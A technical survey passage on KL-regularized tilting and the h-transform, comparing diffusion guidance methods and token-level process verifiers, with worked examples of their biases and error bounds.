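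The usual inference framework exponentiates the *average* reward under the agent's beliefs, which is 0 for the unknown action. With 100 actions and $\beta = 0.5$, the agent tries the unknown action about once in 730 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the resulting "posterior" bears little relation to the agent's actual probability that an action is best. Their alternative, K-learning, exponentiates each possible reward and then averages. This gives the unknown action a weight of $(e^4 + e^{-4})/2 \approx 27.3$ instead of 1, and the agent tries it about once in 28 rounds.

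K-learning thus brings back the optimism that Levine removed. A bonus for variance helps when one try shows whether an action is good, since the agent can then keep or drop it, but does harm when the variance comes from luck that recurs on every try. Whole-history conditioning cannot be right in both cases unless it distinguishes between them.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces Levine's artificial "optimality" variable with a real event, that the truly best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a chain of $L$ states to discover whether the reward at the end is $+1$ or $-1$. The standard method assigns leaving and continuing about the same value at each state, so the agent needs on the order of $2^L$ attempts to reach the end. With the real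 event, having taken one step is evidence that the reward is $+1$, so the agent continues and needs about two attempts. The exact probabilities of such events are intractable to compute in general, so the paper proposes an approximation called VAPOR.

### Agents that keep their best run

*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies the posterior view to agents built on models whose weights the developer cannot access. It runs 15 copies of the agent in parallel. At chosen steps, a learned value function scores the copies, and the method drops some low-scoring copies and duplicates some high-scoring ones. At the end, it keeps the run with the highest reward. In a simulated web shop, an agent based on Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.159 with a single run, 0.562 with the best of 15 independent runs, and 0.625 with this method.

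A footnote in the paper includes the environment's transitions in the policy, so the target tilts the probabilities of tool responses as well as those of the agent's choices. The proof that this target equals the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes over all distributions of histories, including those in which the tools behave differently. Training can change only the agent, so the optimum it can reach matches this target in a deterministic environment but not in a random one.

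Whether this matters depends on how the winning run is used. If the run itself is the product, such as a finished program, the user keeps the benefit of its luck. If someone has to carry out the same actions again, the luck may not recur. In the safe-and-risky example, the best of 15 reference runs has an average reward of 2.07, but repeating the winning action yields only 0.62 on average, slightly less than the reference policy's 0.65.

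While the runs are in progress, the practical method is less optimistic than its target because its value function is trained to predict the later reward itself, not the logarithm of the reward's averaged exponential. With an ordinary squared-error loss, this removes the bonus for variance, but the final selection by realized reward still favours lucky runs.

### Prompts

An agent also cannot control the state in which a history begins. Levine notes that exact inference conditions the starting state along with everything else. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and users choose it.

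The KL-regularized objective leaves the prompt distribution unchanged because each prompt $x$ has its own tilted distribution, with its own partition function $Z(x)$. Tilting prompts and answers together would multiply the frequency of each prompt by $Z(x)$, up to a constant. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% pass rate under the reference model, and half are hard, with a 1% pass rate. At $\beta = 0.2$, the partition functions are about 134 for easy prompts and 2.47 for hard ones. Under the joint tilt, 99% of answers pass, mainly because 98% of the prompts are easy. With a separate $Z$ for each prompt, half the prompts are still hard, the model passes 60% of them, and its overall pass rate is 80%.

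The same shift can enter a training set by accident. If a developer draws prompts at random, generates one answer to each and keeps the answers that pass, the resulting set will contain mostly easy prompts and few hard ones, although the answers to each prompt will still have the right relative frequencies. Drawing answers to each prompt until one passes avoids the shift but takes much more computation for hard prompts.

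### Starting noise

A diffusion model begins with random noise, which plays the same mathematical role as a prompt. Let $X_0$ be the starting noise and $X_1$ the final image. The optimal control changes the steps between them but not the distribution of $X_0$. From a given start $x_0$, it produces images with probability density

$$p(x_1 \mid x_0) = \frac{\pi_0(x_1 \mid x_0)\,e^{r(x_1)/\beta}}{h(x_0)},$$

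where $h(x_0)$ is the h-function at the start. Averaging over the original starting noise gives

$$p(x_1) = \pi_0(x_1)\,e^{r(x_1)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{1}{h(X_0)} \,\Big|\, X_1 = x_1\right].$$

The last factor is a bias that lowers the probability of images whose starting noise tends to lead to high rewards. Developers want a separate normalization for each prompt, since the model should answer every question it gets, but they have no interest in preserving the frequency of particular noise patterns. If the noise and the final image are independent, $h(X_0) = Z$ for every start, and the bias disappears.

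Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, derived this bias and a way to remove it. They start from the fact that many random processes produce the same images. A flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, learns a velocity $b$ that carries noise to images without any randomness along the way. One can add noise of size $\sigma_t$ and compensate with an extra drift:

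$$dX_t = \left[b(X_t, t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log p_t(X_t)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the state at time $t$. The distribution at each time stays the same whatever $\sigma_t$ is, but the final image depends less on its starting noise when $\sigma_t$ is larger.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose standard normal numbers stand in for images, $r(x) = x$, $\beta = 1$, and the model follows straight paths from noise to image. The exact tilt has mean 1. If the start and end of a path have correlation $\rho$, the optimally controlled process has mean $1 - \rho^2$. When the noise level $\sigma$ is constant, $\rho = e^{-\pi\sigma^2/4}$.

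| Noise during generation | Correlation of start and end | Mean after optimal control (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| Memoryless schedule | 0 | 1 |

The h-function here is exact, so the shortfall has nothing to do with estimation error.

### The memoryless schedule

For straight paths, the schedule in the last row is

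$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-t)}{t}}.$$

The noise schedule is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end, so the process scrambles the starting noise at once and then settles on an image. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a property of this schedule that makes it easy to see why the final image is independent of the starting noise. Given the state at time $t$, the final image has the same distribution as in training, where the state is $(1-t)$ times fresh noise plus $t$ times an image. At $t = 0$ the state is pure noise, which carries no information about the image.

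A computer cannot simulate infinite noise, so *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis at a small positive time. In the one-dimensional case, starting at $t = 0.01$ reduces the shift in the mean by only about 0.01%.

Other schedules with enough early noise also make the start and the end independent. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use the memoryless schedule if users want to choose any noise level afterwards, because only that schedule preserves the relation between the model's velocity and its score, $\nabla \log p_t$. DDPM, an early diffusion sampler, already follows it when its steps are very small. The samplers that most people use add no noise, so a developer has to switch to the noisy process for fine-tuning and can then switch back. The developer could instead train another model to supply tilted starting noise, but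 that means learning a second distribution.

The training method, also called Adjoint Matching, learns the control by regression. It generates images with the current control and the memoryless noise, computes the gradient of $-r/\beta$ at each finished image, and carries that gradient backwards along the path through the reference model's drift:

$$\tilde a_1 = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla r(X_1), \qquad \frac{d\tilde a_t}{dt} = -\tilde a_t^\top\,\nabla b_0(X_t, t),$$

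where $b_0$ is the full drift of the noisy reference process. The vector $-\tilde a_t$ measures how a small push at time $t$ would change the final $r/\beta$ if the reference drift carried it forward. The network then learns a control $u$ close to $-\sigma_t\tilde a_t$ by least squares. The only stationary point of this loss is the optimal control, at least when the optimization can reach any function. The method needs no importance weights, whose variance grows exponentially with dimension, and omits terms of the usual gradient calculation that average to zero at the optimum. In image experiments it improved realism and agreement with the prompt over earlier fine-tuning methods, and kept good diversity. The guarantee assumes that the reference model learned its training distribution perfectly.

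### Samplers without noise

When $\sigma = 0$, each state has only one possible next state, so reweighting has no effect. The correction $\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla \log h$ is zero, and the controlled sampler is the same as the reference sampler. If we condition on a hard event and the starting noise leads to an image outside it, then $h = 0$ and the conditioned process is undefined. Changing the drift would also make the KL divergence from the reference process infinite, since the new path has probability zero under that process. Any selection would have to come from the choice of starting noise.

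Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *h-Flow*, meet this obstacle when editing images with a noise-free model. They replace the model with a noisy process that has the same distribution at each time, apply the h-transform there, and convert the result back. With time running from noise to image, the final equation is

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = b(x_t, t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log h(x_t, t).$$

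The noisy process gets the full correction, $\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log h$. Removing its noise means subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log(p_t h)$, where $\nabla \log(p_t h)$ is the score of the tilted distribution, and this removes half the correction. The schedule $\sigma_t$ is still the memoryless schedule of the noisy process, although the final sampler adds no noise.

In the one-dimensional example, the original noise-free sampler turns a starting value $x$ into the output $x$, and the converted one turns it into $x + 1/\beta$. The two samplers have no paths in common, so the KL divergence between the two processes is infinite. But the KL divergence between their output distributions is only $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats, which equals the divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference.

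## Guidance in diffusion models compared with the optimal control

The optimal control for a diffusion model adds a multiple of $\nabla \log h$ at each step. Practical guidance has to use a substitute for this term, which can produce a distribution other than the tilted one even when the tilted distribution exists and the reward is correct.

### Three substitutes for the h-function

The simplest substitute looks at one predicted image. A diffusion network can estimate $\hat x(x)$, the average of the clean images that could follow from the state $x$. The sampler evaluates the reward there and uses

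$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(X_1)/\beta} \mid X_t = x\right] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla r(\hat x(x)),$$

where $X_1$ is the finished image. Denker, Didi and colleagues (2024), in *DEFT*, trace a family of image-reconstruction methods back to this approximation of the h-transform. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, rely on it too, and note that their error bound does not cover the bias it causes. The average image can be unlike any image the model would finish. If half the completions are at $-3$, half are at $3$, and $r(x) = -x^2$, the predicted image is 0 and has reward 0, while every real completion has reward $-9$.

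A second method, the plug-in estimator, samples $k$ completions from the current state, averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over them, and takes the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Each completion takes extra computation, so $k$ is usually small.

Most text-to-image systems use a third method, classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022. The network makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates from the second through the first:

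$$\nabla \log p_t(x) + \omega\left[\nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x)\right].$$

By Bayes' rule the bracket is $\nabla \log \Pr(c \mid X_t = x)$. At $\omega = 1$ this is the exact h-transform for the event that the image has caption $c$. Users typically set $\omega$ well above 1 to get images that match the prompt more closely. The natural target is then the reference distribution multiplied by $\Pr(c \mid \text{image})^\omega$, which is the tilt for the reward $\log \Pr(c \mid \text{image})$ with $\beta = 1/\omega$. The h-function for this target averages $\Pr(c \mid \text{image})^\omega$ over completions. Classifier-free guidance instead averages $\Pr(c \mid \text{image})$ and then raises the average to the power $\omega$. The results differ unless $\omega = 1$ or $X_t$ already determines the outcome.

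Suppose every finished image either is or is not a dog, so the caption's probability given the image is 1 or 0. Raising that probability to the power $\omega$ doesn't change it, so the target is the ordinary conditional distribution for every $\omega$. But the sampler still applies $\omega$ times the optimal control.

Dandapanthula and Boffi credit Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) with showing, for mixtures of Gaussians, that classifier-free guidance can strengthen the signal but distort the weights of the modes, the separate clusters of probable outputs. When Wang and colleagues tested guidance at $\omega = 4$ on two-dimensional distributions shaped like branching trees, it removed stray points but also shrank the branches and lost their outer parts. Their alternative passes the difference between the two predictions back through the derivative of the network. On ImageNet it lowered the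 FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 sampling steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25. This is a clear gain in image quality, but FID does not measure the distance to a tilted distribution.

### The logarithm of an average

The average of $k$ sampled weights is an unbiased estimate of $h$, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of $\log h$. For example, if one completion in ten has weight $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and the rest have weight 1, then $h \approx 15.7$ and $\log h \approx 2.76$. With one sample, the logarithm is 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With eight samples, it averages 1.83.

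Guidance uses the gradient, so the direction of the error matters too. Write each completion as a smooth function of the current state and some random noise, and let $\nabla r(X_1)$ be the derivative of its reward with respect to the state. Then

$$\nabla \log h = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(X_1)/\beta}\,\nabla r(X_1)\right]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(X_1)/\beta}\right]}.$$

The exact guidance is thus an average of reward gradients in which better completions have larger weights. With a single sample, the weight appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, so the estimate averages to $\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla \mathbb{E}[r(X_1) \mid X_t = x]$, the gradient of the plain expected reward. If the reward has a smooth peak, the completions nearest the peak have the largest weights and the smallest gradients, so ignoring the weights makes the guidance too strong.

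### A Gaussian target

In June 2026, Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated how much this matters in a case they could solve exactly. The reference distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, and the reward is $r(x) = -\|x - a\|^2$, which is largest at $a$. We write $s = \sigma^2/\beta$. They use the noise-free sampler from the end of the previous section, and the memoryless schedule sets the strength of the guidance. As the steps get smaller, the random errors in the guidance average out along each trajectory, leaving only the bias.

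Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction $2s/(1+2s)$ of the way from $\mu$ to $a$ and multiplies the variance by $1/(1+2s)$. One-sample guidance moves the mean by the fraction

$$\sqrt{\pi s}\;e^{-s}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{s}), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{u^2}\,du,$$

and multiplies the variance by $e^{-2s}$. At $s = 1$ the exact tilt goes two thirds of the way and keeps a third of the variance. One-sample guidance goes 108% of the way, past the best possible output, and keeps 13.5% of the variance. At $s = 5$ the exact tilt keeps 9% of the variance and one-sample guidance keeps 0.005%, so its outputs are almost identical.

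The over-optimization here comes entirely from the estimate of $\nabla \log h$, because the reward is a simple quadratic and the reference model is perfect. People often blame such over-optimization on flaws in learned reward models. Guidance at the predicted clean image gives the same result in this example, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear, so its average over completions equals its value at the average completion.

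Removing the noise from the sampler makes the error worse. If the sampler keeps the memoryless noise and adds the full one-sample guidance, a similar calculation gives a mean shift of $1 - e^{-2s}$ and a variance factor of $(1 - e^{-4s})/(4s)$. At $s = 1$ these are 86% and 25%. The mean no longer overshoots, and for large $s$ the variance is about half the correct value instead of exponentially small. The noisy and noise-free samplers give the same result when the guidance is exact, but errors in the guidance affect them differently.

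### More samples or weaker guidance

More completions reduce the bias, and Potaptchik and colleagues proved that it vanishes as $k$ goes to infinity. Dandapanthula and Boffi show how slow this can be. In the Gaussian example, the distribution of outputs with one sample can be turned into the distribution with $k$ samples by moving each output at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, and the constant does not depend on the dimension.

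This is because the weights apply only to completions that the sampler drew. The largest of $k$ standard normal values is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$. Early in generation, with $\sigma^2 = \beta = 1$, the exact guidance needs a weighted average of completions that lies two thirds of the way from $\mu$ to $a$. If $a$ is three standard deviations from $\mu$, the average must shift by two, which requires at least eight samples. If $a$ is fifteen standard deviations away, the shift is ten, which requires at least $e^{50}$ samples, or more than $10^{21}$. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only when the reward favors completions far outside the reference distribution.

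For this reward there is a much cheaper correction, called reward damping. Suppose the completions from the current state are Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ in each direction. The average of $e^{-\|X_1 - a\|^2/\beta}$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|m - a\|^2}{\beta + 2v}\right).$$

One-sample guidance has $\beta$ in the denominator where it should have $\beta + 2v$. The repair is to use a penalty that changes during generation,

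$$\beta_t = \beta + 2v_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = \beta = 1$, guidance starts at a third of its usual strength and reaches full strength when the image is finished. A constant reduction does not work as well, since holding guidance at about 44% of its usual strength gives the right mean but too much variance.

| Guidance, with $\sigma^2/\beta = 1$ | Mean, fraction of the way to the optimum | Variance remaining |
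|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 67% | 33% |
| One sample, noise-free sampler | 108% | 13.5% |
| One sample, noisy sampler | 86% | 25% |
| One sample at 44% strength, noise-free | 67% | 41% |
| One sample with damping, noise-free | 67% | 33% |

Damping is exact only when the distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the reward is this quadratic. For images, the user tunes $\sigma$ as a setting.

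Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance raised it by removing the welder in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist or candles in the prompt. It also washed out the orange fur of a fox. With ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, ordinary guidance did not produce the prompt's split scene of a miner above and below ground. Damping avoided these failures at least as well as eight-sample guidance, with an eighth of the computation per step. These comparisons use example pictures, and nobody knows what the exact tilt would look like for such a model, so they are evidence of less reward hacking but not of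 correct sampling.

### Choosing between separated modes

Plug-in guidance has a second problem, which damping does not fix. It has no effect when the reward's gradient is zero at almost every completion. For example, suppose the reference distribution has two equally likely modes, at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and the reward is $-R$ for negative outputs and 0 for the rest. Under the exact tilt, the output is nonnegative with probability $1/(1 + e^{-R/\beta})$. Under plug-in guidance, that probability is $1/2$ for any $R$ and $k$, because the reward is flat on each side of zero.

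Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this by starting from several different noise patterns. With $n$ runs, the output is nonnegative with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. At $R/\beta = 5$ the target probability is 99.3%, and seven runs give 99.2%. But the right $n$ depends on the size of the reward. At $R/\beta = 1$ the target is 73%, which two runs roughly match and ten runs overshoot, at 99.9%.

Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that the failure also occurs when rewards aren't flat, because a completion usually lands in the mode nearest the current state, so a distant mode hardly affects the guidance however high its reward. This is too strong as a claim about average guidance. For a smooth reward, one-sample guidance averages to the gradient of the expected reward, which grows with the difference in reward between modes. This growth comes from rare noise values at which the gradient is very large because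 a tiny change in the state switches the completion from one mode to the other. A sampler that takes a few dozen steps will seldom draw such a value, so they may still be right in practice.

Their experiments suggest the same. They guided FLUX.1-dev with a reward from a vision-language model that judged whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Plug-in guidance exploited the reward without producing a good sign, damping helped slightly, and best-of-$n$ helped substantially. On a checkerboard distribution, where they could compute the exact tilt, combining best-of-$n$ with damping came closest to it.

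### Estimating h without reward gradients

DOIT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, handles flat rewards because it never differentiates the reward. Let $\phi(x' \mid x)$ be the Gaussian density of the sampler's next state $x'$, and let the target be the reference model conditioned on an event $E$. Then

$$\nabla h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_E\, \nabla_x \log \phi(X' \mid x)\right],$$

where the average runs over complete simulations from $x$. In effect, the sampler pushes in the average direction of the next steps that led to success. The same construction covers a tilt when its density ratio to the reference is bounded, by way of a random acceptance event like the one described earlier.

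Zhu and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on the total variation distance between DOIT's outputs and the conditioned distribution, and report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, a set of benchmarks for learning control from recorded data. The estimate divides by $\hat h$, so they set a minimum value for the denominator to keep the estimate from becoming too large when successes are rare. If $h = 0.001$ and the sampler simulates 50 completions, 95% of batches contain no success and give no guidance. They regard this as a limitation of the reference model rather than of their method, but it remains a problem for users who need the rare output.

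The gradient-free estimate is biased because it divides one estimate by another. Takakura and colleagues tested a close variant with a Gaussian target and the reward $r(x) = x$, for which plug-in guidance has no bias. With one completion, the weight cancels and the remaining direction averages to zero, which leaves no guidance on average. With eight completions, even if all the weight falls on the largest of eight normal draws, the shift averages only 1.42 standard deviations. If the remaining standard deviation is $3\beta$, the exact guidance needs a shift of three standard deviations, so the estimate supplies less than half of it. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the quadratic example, where plug-in guidance was too strong.

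Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, train a separate network to predict $h$ instead of estimating it again at every step. Because $h$ is the conditional mean of $e^{r/\beta}$ given the noisy state, least-squares regression of $e^{r/\beta}$ on that state recovers $h$ as the amount of data goes to infinity. However, a close fit to $h$ can still have a very inaccurate gradient. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Chang et al. therefore add a gradient penalty to the regression and prove that both the fitted function and its gradient converge. They also bound the Wasserstein distance between the generated distribution and the target. If the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the rates in these results depend on the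 dimension of that subspace.

Their method needs neither the gradient of the reward nor samples from the target. The earlier DEFT method of Denker and colleagues trained a correction network only 4–9% the size of the original model, but needed training pairs of clean images and measurements. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the new method came closer to the tilted target than the baselines, and it beat a predicted-image method at removing blur and filling in missing parts of images. The convergence results apply when there is enough data. If the training set has no high-reward outputs, the method has no examples of a high value of $h$ to learn from.

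### Steepest Guidance

Takakura and colleagues avoid the logarithm by changing the goal. Their Steepest Guidance replaces $\nabla \log h$ with $\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla \mathbb{E}[r(X_1) \mid X_t = x]$, the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given KL penalty. A sample average estimates this without bias using only reward values, if the completions come from the right distribution. They prove that the expected reward rises by exactly twice the KL penalty, so the KL-regularized objective always improves. A gain of $\Delta$ corresponds to a KL divergence of $\Delta/(2\beta)$ nats over the whole process.

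For a smooth reward, one-sample plug-in guidance averages to this same direction. Steepest Guidance therefore has the same bias relative to the tilt, and the 86% and 25% in the table apply to it too. Its advantage is that it can also use a flat reward. In a test with modes at $-3$ and $3$ and a reward of 10 for nonnegative outputs, its samples reached the correct mode, but their distribution within that mode had the wrong shape. Finite-sample estimates of the h-transform sometimes led to the wrong mode.

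A regularized version adds noise and a pull towards the reference distribution. In the same Gaussian example, with guidance ten times as strong as before, it moves the mean 66% of the way and keeps 35% of the variance, close to the exact tilt's 67% and 33%. Takakura and colleagues prove that this version converges to the optimum as the guidance gets stronger, both for rewards that average over outputs and for some more general objectives. The proof assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which a noisy gradient method spreads quickly over the whole distribution. The constant in that inequality is very poor when the distribution has widely separated modes.

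On FLUX.1-dev, 32 images for one prompt had an average ImageReward of 0.05 without guidance, 0.45 with DOIT and 1.66 with plain Steepest Guidance. Each method's strength was tuned to raise the reward, so the comparison shows which method raised it most. A sampler that overshoots the tilt would also do well on that measure.

### Correcting the guidance by replica exchange

Yu, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, accept that guidance will be wrong and correct its output with a random accept-or-reject test. Their method keeps one unfinished generation at each of many noise levels, from pure noise to a finished image, and stores the whole path that led to it. To exchange two neighbours, it extends the noisier path by one guided step and deletes the last step of the cleaner one. The test compares a weight for the newly added step with the same weight for the deleted step:

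$$w(x, x') = \frac{G'(x')}{G(x)} \cdot \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{Q(x' \mid x)}.$$

Here $P$ is the reference model's step, $Q$ is the guided step, and $G$ and $G'$ are estimates of $h$ before and after the step. At the finished image, the estimate is $e^{r/\beta}$. The method accepts the exchange with probability equal to the smaller of 1 and the new weight divided by the old one.

If the guesses are the true h-function and the steps follow the h-transform, all the weights are equal and the method accepts every exchange. Wrong guesses lead to more rejections, but in the long run the finished images still follow the exact tilted distribution. None of the other remedies here guarantees this when the guidance is approximate. The target is a tilt of the distribution the sampler produces, including any errors in the network, so the method does not correct a poor reference model.

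Good guidance still matters for speed. Without guidance, the chance of rejection at each exchange shrinks only as the square root of the step size, so the sum of these chances over all levels grows without limit as the steps get finer. With guidance, the sum approaches a finite number $\Lambda$, and under a simplifying assumption, a fresh start from noise reaches the finished level about every $2 + 2\Lambda$ iterations. But memory use grows as the square of the number of levels.

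Yu and colleagues compared ENCORE with CREPE, an earlier exchange method that adds noise back instead of storing paths and is exact only if the sampler perfectly reverses the noising process. Both matched the target on a one-dimensional mixture with six modes. After a change to the amount of noise in each step, the Wasserstein error was 0.015 for ENCORE and 0.650 for CREPE. In simulations of alanine dipeptide restricted to a rarely visited region, the total variation error was 0.012 for ENCORE, 0.027 for CREPE and 0.037 for two methods that resample a population of partial outputs. On DMD2, a fast image generator, ENCORE got about the same reward as one of those resampling methods, with a diversity score of 3.28 compared with the other method's 1.47.

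### When high-reward outputs are rare

Damping and predicted-image guidance follow the slope of the reward from the sampler's current position, so they need no high-reward samples but don't help when the reward is flat. DOIT, Doob's matching and best-of-$n$ all need to draw high-reward outputs to find where the reward is high. ENCORE also needs them in a finite run, because its accept-or-reject test can only accept outputs that the guidance proposes.

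Steepest Guidance needs such samples to estimate its direction, and it would struggle with rare outputs even if it knew the direction exactly. Take a pass-or-fail reward, and let $q$ be the current chance that the finished image passes under the reference model. With a memoryless schedule, $q$ starts at the reference pass rate $p$ and ends at 0 or 1. Without guidance it moves like Brownian motion, up to a change in the speed of time. Steepest Guidance adds a constant drift of $1/\beta$ on the same clock. The standard formula for which end such a process reaches first gives

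$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2p/\beta}}{1 - e^{-2/\beta}}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ this equals the exact tilt's pass rate, which is consistent with the correct choice of mode in the test above. For rare successes it is far too small, because it grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$, while the tilt's pass rate grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reference pass rate | Exact tilt | Ideal Steepest Guidance | Chance that eight completions from the start include a pass |
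|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 0.0001 | 69% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

When $p$ is one in a million, Steepest Guidance passes half the time at $1/\beta \approx 347{,}000$, with a KL divergence of about 87,000 nats over the process. The tilt with the same pass rate has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats.

*DOHF* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rarity of successes by changing the proposal distribution. In each round, it estimates $\nabla \log h$ from the current model's outputs, much as DOIT does, and trains the correction into the network. The updated network then generates the next batch. Successes become more common from round to round, so later estimates are based on more of them. Because each round tilts the current model rather than $\pi_0$, the final target depends on when training stops, as it did for repeated policy updates in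 language models.

Their cleanest test uses a mixture of two Gaussians, one of which holds 1% of the probability. Each output is weighted by the probability that it came from the rare Gaussian, so a single exact tilt gives only that Gaussian. A guidance network trained for 2,000 updates on samples from the fixed reference model put 14.88% of outputs in the rare Gaussian. DOHF put 100% there after 200 updates, with a mean of $(-0.82, -0.88)$ compared with the exact $(-1, -1)$. Both methods should have reached nearly 100%, so the difference comes from estimation, and it strongly favours updating the proposal.

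2,000 iterations of DOHF raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a test of whether images follow compositional prompts, from 41% to 63% when the original and trained models both used classifier-free guidance. A measure of variety among images for the same prompt fell from 0.674 to 0.521.

A harder test shows how DOHF depends on its first samples. The task was to generate 12-by-12 tables of the months in which 82 descendants of Queen Victoria were born and died, with the row and column totals fixed at their historical values. None of 500,000 tables drawn from the starting distribution had all the right totals. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the model nothing to learn from, so Guo and colleagues used a reward that fell exponentially with the squared errors in the totals. The average standardized error dropped from 0.80 to 0.21, compared with 0.38 for guidance trained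 on the fixed reference model. But when the updated model generated its own training data, it collapsed to nearly identical tables. Guo and colleagues had to return to sampling from the original model at each iteration, so a better proposal cannot explain the improvement.

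## Token-by-token control of language models

A diffusion sampler can follow the slope of an estimated h-function, but a language model has to choose between separate tokens. It can use the h-transform directly, with an estimate $\hat h$ in place of $h$. At each position, a second network scores the text so far with each candidate token added. The sampler multiplies each candidate's reference probability by its score, renormalizes, and draws a token:

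$$\hat\pi(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\,\hat h(y_{<t}v)}{\sum_{v'} \pi_0(v' \mid y_{<t})\,\hat h(y_{<t}v')}.$$

Researchers call the second network a process verifier or process reward model because it scores unfinished work. For a pass-or-fail reward, it estimates the chance that the finished text will pass. *KARL* (2026) describes a practical version in which a 4-billion-parameter model scores several candidate continuations at each step of an agent's work, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This method searches for a good answer and isn't designed to sample from the tilted distribution.

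### How errors accumulate

Suppose that $\log \hat h$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\log h$ at every prefix. Then the numerator above and the sum in the denominator are each off by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so each token's probability is off by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon}$. Over $T$ tokens, these factors multiply to at most $e^{2\epsilon T}$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 500$, this bound is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, even though each estimate of $h$ is within about 1% of the true value.

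This is a worst case, and a very unusual one. Let $\delta(v)$ be the error in $\log \hat h$ after candidate $v$. Then

$$\frac{\hat\pi(v \mid y_{<t})}{\pi^*(v \mid y_{<t})} = \frac{e^{\delta(v)}}{\sum_{v'} \pi^*(v' \mid y_{<t})\, e^{\delta(v')}}.$$

An error cancels if it is the same for every candidate token. A token gains nearly the full factor $e^{2\epsilon}$ only if the network overrates it and underrates almost everything else, so it must be an unlikely token. An output that is 22,000 times too probable would consist of 500 such tokens. For typical outputs, the errors mostly offset one another. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, each token adds at most $\epsilon^2/2$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)$, so the total for 500 tokens is at most 0.025 nats. No event's probability can then be off by more than about 0.11. That is good enough for most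 uses, but it gives no protection when the event of interest has a probability of one in a million.

Larger errors in the estimate seriously distort the sampler's output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the reference model writes a, b and c with equal probability, and the target forbids c. The estimate is exact except that it is too high by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ after every a. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 500 tokens, the sampler writes 262 a's on average instead of 250. The standard deviation of this count is only 11, so the sampler gets the probabilities of some events wrong by about 0.4.

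In the other example, the estimate lags one token behind. The reference model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target multiplies an output's weight by $e$ for each 1, so a 1 should appear 73% of the time. The lagging estimate gives both candidates the same score, so the sampler generates 1 half the time, as it would with no guidance. The estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but over 500 tokens the KL divergence from the target is 60 nats.

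Errors also cancel between steps if the estimate is consistent, meaning that its value at each prefix equals its average one token later under the reference model. Each denominator then cancels against the previous numerator, leaving $\hat\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\hat h(y)/\hat h(\text{empty prefix})$. This probability is off by at most a factor of $e^{2\epsilon}$, however long the text is. Ordinary regression does not guarantee that a network's estimates are consistent.

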